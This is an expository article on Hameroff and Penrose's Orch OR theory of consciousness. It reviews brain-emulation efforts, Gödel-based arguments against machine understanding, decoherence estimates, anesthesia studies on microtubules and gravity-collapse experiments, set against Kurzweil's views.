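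Biologists have worked out the avoiding reaction in detail, and it requires very little computation. A bump at the front opens channels in the cell's outer membrane, which changes the voltage across it. This change opens calcium channels in the cilia, and the calcium that enters reverses their beat. The cell then pumps the calcium out and swims forward again. A touch at the rear shifts the voltage the other way, and the cell speeds up.

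Two lines of experiment show that the membrane controls which way the cell swims. Ching Kung bred mutants that cannot swim backward because their calcium channels don't work. They are called "pawns", after the chess piece. In 1972 Yutaka Naitoh and Hiroshi Kaneko used detergent to destroy the membrane's control of the cell while leaving the cilia intact. The treated cells still swam when given chemical fuel, and they swam backward when the experimenters raised the calcium level. The microtubules in the cilia were part of the machinery that moved the cell, and calcium set the direction.

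Learning is harder to explain this way. Hameroff cites Beatrice Gelber's experiments from the 1950s, in which paramecia seemed to learn to approach a wire that she had baited with bacteria. Critics at the time suspected that leftover food was attracting them. In 2021 Samuel Gershman and colleagues reviewed the disputes and argued that biologists had dismissed learning in single cells too quickly. If they are right, cells can store information internally without synapses, which supports Hameroff's general complaint about models that include no detail below the level of the synapse. Microtubules could hold the memory, as could chemical changes to other proteins or to DNA, but none of this requires 10^16 operations per second.

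Hameroff's challenge to simulate a paramecium would also require only about a hundredth of the Frontier supercomputer's speed, at his own rate for one cell. But the cell's tubulins can't be simulated yet, because nobody has measured the rules by which they would switch.

### The state of brain emulation

Missing measurements have held back whole-brain models as well. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a map of the connections between them was published in 1986 by John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues. Any modern laptop can simulate 302 simple neurons, yet as of 2025 no model reproduced everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not the strength of each connection or the effects of signaling chemicals that drift between cells.

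Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The model predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and tests on living flies confirmed most of the predictions. It did this with the kind of simplified neuron Hameroff objects to; he told Skeptiko that treating a neuron as a simple switch is "an insult to neurons." The model runs on a laptop. It reproduces some of the fly's circuits, but it doesn't learn and it leaves out hunger and other internal states, so it falls well short of emulating a fly.

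In mice, researchers are short of both data and computing power. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger. Later that year, a team from the Allen Institute and Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex of roughly nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulated neurons had branches and electrical channels, making them much more detailed than the fly model's. The team built much of the wiring from general data about cell types and connections, because nobody had mapped an entire mouse cortex.

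None of these models includes computation in microtubules. The ones that work show that some circuits can be imitated without it, as Watts's model of hearing had already suggested. So many ordinary measurements are missing that the models' failures aren't yet evidence that microtubules compute.

Research supports Hameroff's view that a neuron is more than a switch. David Beniaguev and colleagues reported in 2021 that an artificial neural network needed five to eight layers to match the behavior of one detailed simulated neuron from the cortex. Most of that complexity came from a type of receptor in the membrane of the dendrites. When the researchers removed those receptors from the simulation, a much shallower network was enough. An emulator may therefore need many more operations per neuron than the simplest models use, even if microtubules do no computation.

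## Quantum effects and consciousness: the dispute since 2009

Even if Hameroff were right about 10^27 operations per second, that would only postpone Kurzweil's dates. His second argument is more serious for Kurzweil, because it implies that no ordinary computer could be conscious, however fast it ran. He turned to it because he couldn't say how computation in microtubules would explain feeling. Hameroff, in *Research Overview*, now describes consciousness as "more like music than computation." The argument has three premises, the first of them entirely Penrose's:

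1. Human understanding is noncomputable, as Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem.
2. The noncomputable ingredient comes from objective reduction, and conscious experience occurs only in such collapses.
3. An ordinary computer doesn't produce these collapses in orchestrated form.

The third premise allows for collapses in computers, since the theory expects them in all matter. Wiest and Puniani (2025) explain in *Conscious active inference II* that a collapse outside living things is only a "proto-conscious" event, whereas microtubules organize collapses into experience. A program's next step wouldn't depend on the collapses in the computer chip running it.

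### Gödel, Turing and machine proofs

Kurzweil replies to the first premise that people face the same limits as machines. One of his examples in *The Singularity Is Near* is the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The task is to find which simple program with a given number of internal states writes the most 1s before stopping. No program can do this for every number of states, because it would have to identify all the programs that never stop. People can't do it either, since they can work out small cases but soon need a computer's help.

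Kurzweil admits that his broader claim, that an algorithm could simulate any human thought, is a conjecture rather than a theorem. Aaronson replies more directly to Penrose. He is confident that the usual rules of arithmetic are consistent, but he has no idea whether some stronger systems are. He reaches these judgments by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a computer from doing the same. Turing had already made much the same point.

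In his 2016 talk, Penrose argued from evolution rather than from Gödel's theorem. He said that an algorithm for finding mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors escape predators, so natural selection could not have produced one. It must instead have produced a general capacity for understanding, which he holds to be non-algorithmic. Aaronson replied that arguments about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology.

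In 2026, AI systems proved several famous open conjectures, some of them in a form that proof-checking software can verify. This shows that machines can do original mathematics, but it doesn't refute Penrose's first premise, which concerns statements that a fixed set of rules can't prove, such as the consistency of the rules themselves. A proof checker accepts only what follows from its rules, and a program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually find any such result. Gödel's theorem therefore never implied that a machine couldn't find these proofs.

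The AI proofs weaken Penrose's argument from evolution more. Training has given these systems broad mathematical skill, although nobody wrote them an algorithm for mathematical truth. Penrose could answer that they prove theorems without understanding them, but then success in mathematics would no longer be evidence of understanding, and he would need another way to show that people have something machines lack.

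The second premise needs separate support, because a noncomputable process need not feel like anything. Aaronson imagines a device that solves problems no computer can solve, and finds it just as "robotic" as a computer. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, ask which collapses would produce the redness of red, and why. Defenders of Orch OR answer that the ingredients of experience are part of spacetime, and that a collapse gives access to them. Wiest adds that the pattern of entanglement, or quantum linkage, among tubulins corresponds to the unity of a person's experience. Ma and Wang consider this the most developed answer among the quantum theories they review, but still incomplete.

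### The two men since 2009

Hameroff and Kurzweil both spoke at the Singularity Summit on October 3, 2009. According to The New Atlantis, Hameroff told the audience that synchronized brain waves of 30 to 90 cycles per second are the best marker of consciousness. He presented his "conscious pilot" model, in which a zone of synchronized dendrites moves through the brain and acts as the conscious agent. He ran out of time, and the host cut him off before he could answer the only question from the audience.

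Kurzweil closed the day by responding to the other speakers, and said he didn't think quantum phenomena were involved in brain processes. He treated their role in consciousness as a separate issue, and The New Atlantis (2009) questioned how they could matter to consciousness but not to brain processes. In Orch OR they matter to both, so the theory is incompatible with Kurzweil's view of brain processes.

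In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil concedes that Hameroff has made a plausible case for information processing in microtubules, but calls linking this processing to consciousness a leap of faith. He also objects that anesthesia stops many processes in the brain, not just those in microtubules. He admits that he makes his own leap of faith by accepting a machine as conscious once it speaks convincingly about its experiences.

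They appeared at the same event again in June 2013, the Global Future 2045 congress in New York, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov organized to promote radical life extension. Danaylov (2013), in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, recalls that the "usually mild-mannered" Kurzweil went out of his way to say that Orch OR was totally wrong. The words "totally wrong" are Danaylov's summary, and he gives none of Kurzweil's reasons.

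Hameroff and Penrose, who appeared by video, gave a talk there on how to upload consciousness by quantum teleportation, which transfers a quantum state to another place without sending the object that carries it. *The world according to Itskov* (Dambrot, 2013) describes the proposal as sending the states of microtubule qubits from the brain to a different material. Teleportation destroys the original state, so it could move a person's consciousness but not copy it. Hameroff's 1987 plan for downloading minds had also assumed that consciousness could leave the brain.

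Hameroff still allows for conscious machines. According to the podcast Diamond Mind, which interviewed him in April 2025, he believes that silicon computers can't be conscious because they lack quantum properties found only in carbon-based structures, but that quantum computers made of organic molecules might be the future. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Hameroff's position differs from Seth's because his organic quantum computer would not have to be alive.

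Kurzweil has moved closer to Hameroff on one point. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he favors panprotopsychism, which treats the potential for consciousness as a basic feature of the universe. Orch OR makes a similar assumption. Kurzweil thinks that complex information processing like the brain's awakens this potential in any material, whereas Hameroff thinks that orchestrated collapse is required.

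### How long a quantum state could last

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds before decoherence destroyed it. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analyzed the wrong superposition. He had assumed a separation of tens of nanometers, while Orch OR assumes about a millionth of a nanometer. With this and other corrections, they calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) describes the revised times as in line with processes in the nervous system. But a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and the original version of Orch OR needs 25 milliseconds, at least 250 times the revised estimate.

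Hameroff and Penrose have since allowed much faster collapses. Ma and Wang report that the 2014 version of the theory uses times as short as 10^-7 seconds, based on the frequencies at which Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan had found microtubules to resonate. By Penrose's formula, a superposition that collapses ten times sooner must contain ten times as much displaced mass. Scaling up from the original 2 × 10^10 tubulins, and keeping the assumption that 0.1 percent of each neuron's tubulin takes part, gives these totals:

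| Time before collapse | Where the time comes from | Tubulins needed | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 milliseconds | Original Orch OR | 2 × 10^10 | 20,000 |
| 10^-4 seconds | Hagan and colleagues, upper estimate | 5 × 10^12 | 5 million |
| 10^-5 seconds | Hagan and colleagues, lower estimate | 5 × 10^13 | 50 million |
| 10^-7 seconds | Orch OR since 2014 | 5 × 10^15 | 5 billion |
| 10^-13 seconds | Tegmark | 5 × 10^21 | More than the brain has |

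Faster collapse makes decoherence easier to avoid, but the superposition must spread across far more of the brain. The number of neurons involved then no longer matches other researchers' counts, a match that first persuaded Hameroff the theory was serious. Conscious events take hundreds of milliseconds, so Hameroff and Penrose now suggest that slower rhythms arise as beats between microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies, as two mistuned strings produce a slow throb.

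Laura McKemmish and colleagues raised a different objection in 2009, arguing that tubulin can't switch in the way Orch OR requires, partly because of the energy it would take, and that no modification could save the theory. Hameroff replied at a Google workshop, in *Clarifying the Tubulin bit/qubit* (2010), that they had disproved their own misreading of the theory. He defended his account of the forces that drive the switching and described qubits that follow helical paths through the microtubule wall. Shifting electrons along such a path should take less energy than changing a protein's shape. But electrons are so light that atomic nuclei would still have to move with them to bring about Penrose's collapse.

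Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, model the inside of a microtubule as a cavity that traps electromagnetic waves and get coherence times of about 10^-6 seconds. They propose experiments to test this, including a search for a characteristic split in the microtubule's spectrum.

Laboratory measurements have found more modest quantum effects. Aarat Kalra, Gregory Scholes and colleagues excited tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, with light and measured how far the energy traveled between tryptophans. The distance was 6.6 nanometers, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. Ma and Wang write that the energy persisted for about 10^-8 seconds and that classical hopping alone does not easily explain its movement. But a tubulin is about eight nanometers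 long, so the energy traveled less than the length of one protein. Orch OR requires a superposition across billions of tubulins.

Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks of tryptophan in microtubules show superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together and so more strongly than they would separately. Wiest and Puniani stress that this happened at room temperature and grew stronger in larger structures, the opposite of what many people would expect of a fragile quantum effect. The result is good evidence against the view that warm proteins can't support any collective quantum behavior. But superradiance is a state of light and electrons, and nobody has shown that it displaces atomic nuclei, performs a computation or links one neuron to another.

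Most of these results come from microtubules outside living brains. Bandyopadhyay's group reports that microtubule vibrations influence firing in cultured neurons, but Ma and Wang say that other laboratories still need to establish whether this happens in an intact brain under the conditions Orch OR requires.

The most direct claim about living people comes from Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez, who reported in 2022 that a special kind of MRI scan had picked up signals of entanglement in step with the heartbeat. Wiest and Puniani count this as evidence for Orch OR and say that the study's critic offered no classical explanation. Ma and Wang report that he did suggest one, in which blood flow and the pulsing of the brain produce similar signals. They also report that nobody has independently replicated the result. The scan detects hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, so even a confirmed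 signal would not show that microtubules were the source.

### Microtubules and anesthesia

Anesthetics remove consciousness while leaving much other brain activity intact, so Hameroff uses them to connect microtubules with consciousness. He has said that failing to find quantum effects in microtubules, or finding that anesthetics don't dampen them, would effectively falsify Orch OR. In the energy-transfer experiment, the anesthetic etomidate shortened the distance the energy traveled from 6.6 to 5.6 nanometers, and isoflurane shortened it to 5.8.

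Hameroff also describes experiments in Aristide Dogariu's laboratory at the University of Central Florida, where researchers shone pulses of blue light on microtubules, which re-emitted some of the light more than a second later. Both anesthetics shortened the delay, but an anticonvulsant with a similar structure, which doesn't cause unconsciousness, did not. Hameroff attributes the delay to superradiance, although superradiance normally makes molecules emit light sooner.

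Orch OR passed these tests, but the tests were weak. Anesthetics bind to tubulin, and a bound molecule can change how a protein responds to light even if that change has nothing to do with unconsciousness. Hameroff proposes a better test of comparing many anesthetics to see whether those that dampen the effect most are also the most potent in patients. Ma and Wang note that so far only computer modeling has shown such a correlation.

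In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight male rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilizes microtubules, and compared how quickly the anesthetic isoflurane took effect before and after treatment. They counted a rat as unconscious when it could no longer get back on its feet when turned over. The researchers who timed the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug. Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose consciousness after treatment, and the average delay across all eight was 69 seconds (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds).

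The sessions after treatment always came second, so the rats may have become used to the gas. Khan and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that tolerance could explain 40 of the 69 seconds, though their data were also consistent with no tolerance. Four untreated rats also slowed by 69 seconds over sessions spanning about seventy days. Eight outliers had a large influence on the result. Without them, the confidence interval for the difference falls to 13–43 seconds, and 40 seconds of tolerance would account for nearly all of that. An experiment that gave half the rats the drug and the rest a dummy injection over the same period would settle the matter.

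Ma and Wang cite a 2025 mouse study, which used other drugs that act on microtubules, as a broad replication. Evidence from patients is mixed. Women who had received microtubule-stabilizing chemotherapy before breast cancer surgery needed more opioid painkillers and had a stronger blood-pressure response to the first incision, but they didn't need more anesthetic.

If these findings hold up, they will show that microtubules affect anesthesia, but not that quantum effects are responsible. Khan and colleagues accept that anesthetics could interfere with the transport of cargo along microtubules and so weaken signals at synapses. Dubey, Datta and colleagues (2026) studied zebrafish that lacked one of the motor proteins that carry mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, along microtubules (*In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity*). The fish were more sensitive to propofol and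 etomidate and less sensitive to dexmedetomidine, while their sensitivity to ketamine was unchanged. Isoflurane also acts on a calcium channel elsewhere in the cell, according to *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*.

In mice, forms of xenon whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, are weaker anesthetics than forms without it. This result is harder to explain by ordinary chemistry and suggests that a quantum effect plays some part in anesthesia, but the effect could arise in chemical reactions that have nothing to do with microtubules.

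### Tests of gravity-related collapse

Orch OR also depends on Penrose's claim that gravity makes superpositions collapse. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently arrived at the same formula for the collapse time and, unlike Penrose, also described how the collapse unfolds. In his model, a constant random disturbance jostles all particles, so charged ones should give off faint radiation.

Physicists searched for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and published the result in 2021. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events, compared with the 506 expected from known sources of radioactivity, and found no convincing sign of an extra source. The amount of radiation Diósi's model predicts depends on how finely it resolves the positions of masses. The experiment ruled out any resolution finer than 5.4 × 10^-11 meters, including the value of about 5 ×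 10^-12 meters that Penrose's reasoning suggests for germanium. The XENONnT dark-matter detector has since raised the limit to 4.5 × 10^-10 meters.

In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) conclude that the experiment excluded Diósi's model at the resolution Penrose suggests, but did not test the collapse formula itself, because Penrose's own argument doesn't predict any radiation. Several of them worked on the original experiment.

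A group that included Curceanu and Diósi applied the limits to Orch OR in 2022. A coarser resolution slows the collapse, so more tubulins must take part to keep it at 25 milliseconds. The group calculated that a conscious moment would require 4 × 10^17 neurons, about four million times as many as a brain has. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, accepts the calculation but points out that nobody had advocated the version it refutes. Penrose holds that a collapse is instantaneous and acts backward in time, so the particle was never widely spread out and receives no jolt that would make it radiate.

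McQueen thinks Penrose is reasonable to wait for better concepts than those in existing models of collapse. But Penrose's version of collapse still lacks exact mathematics, so radiation detectors can test little of it.

A direct test would put a massive enough object into superposition and time its collapse. William Marshall, Christoph Simon, Penrose and Dirk Bouwmeester proposed using a tiny mirror in 2003, but experimenters still can't shield such an object well enough from heat and other disturbances. If they succeed and the superposition outlasts Penrose's predicted time, the physics Orch OR depends on will be wrong, regardless of any findings about microtubules.
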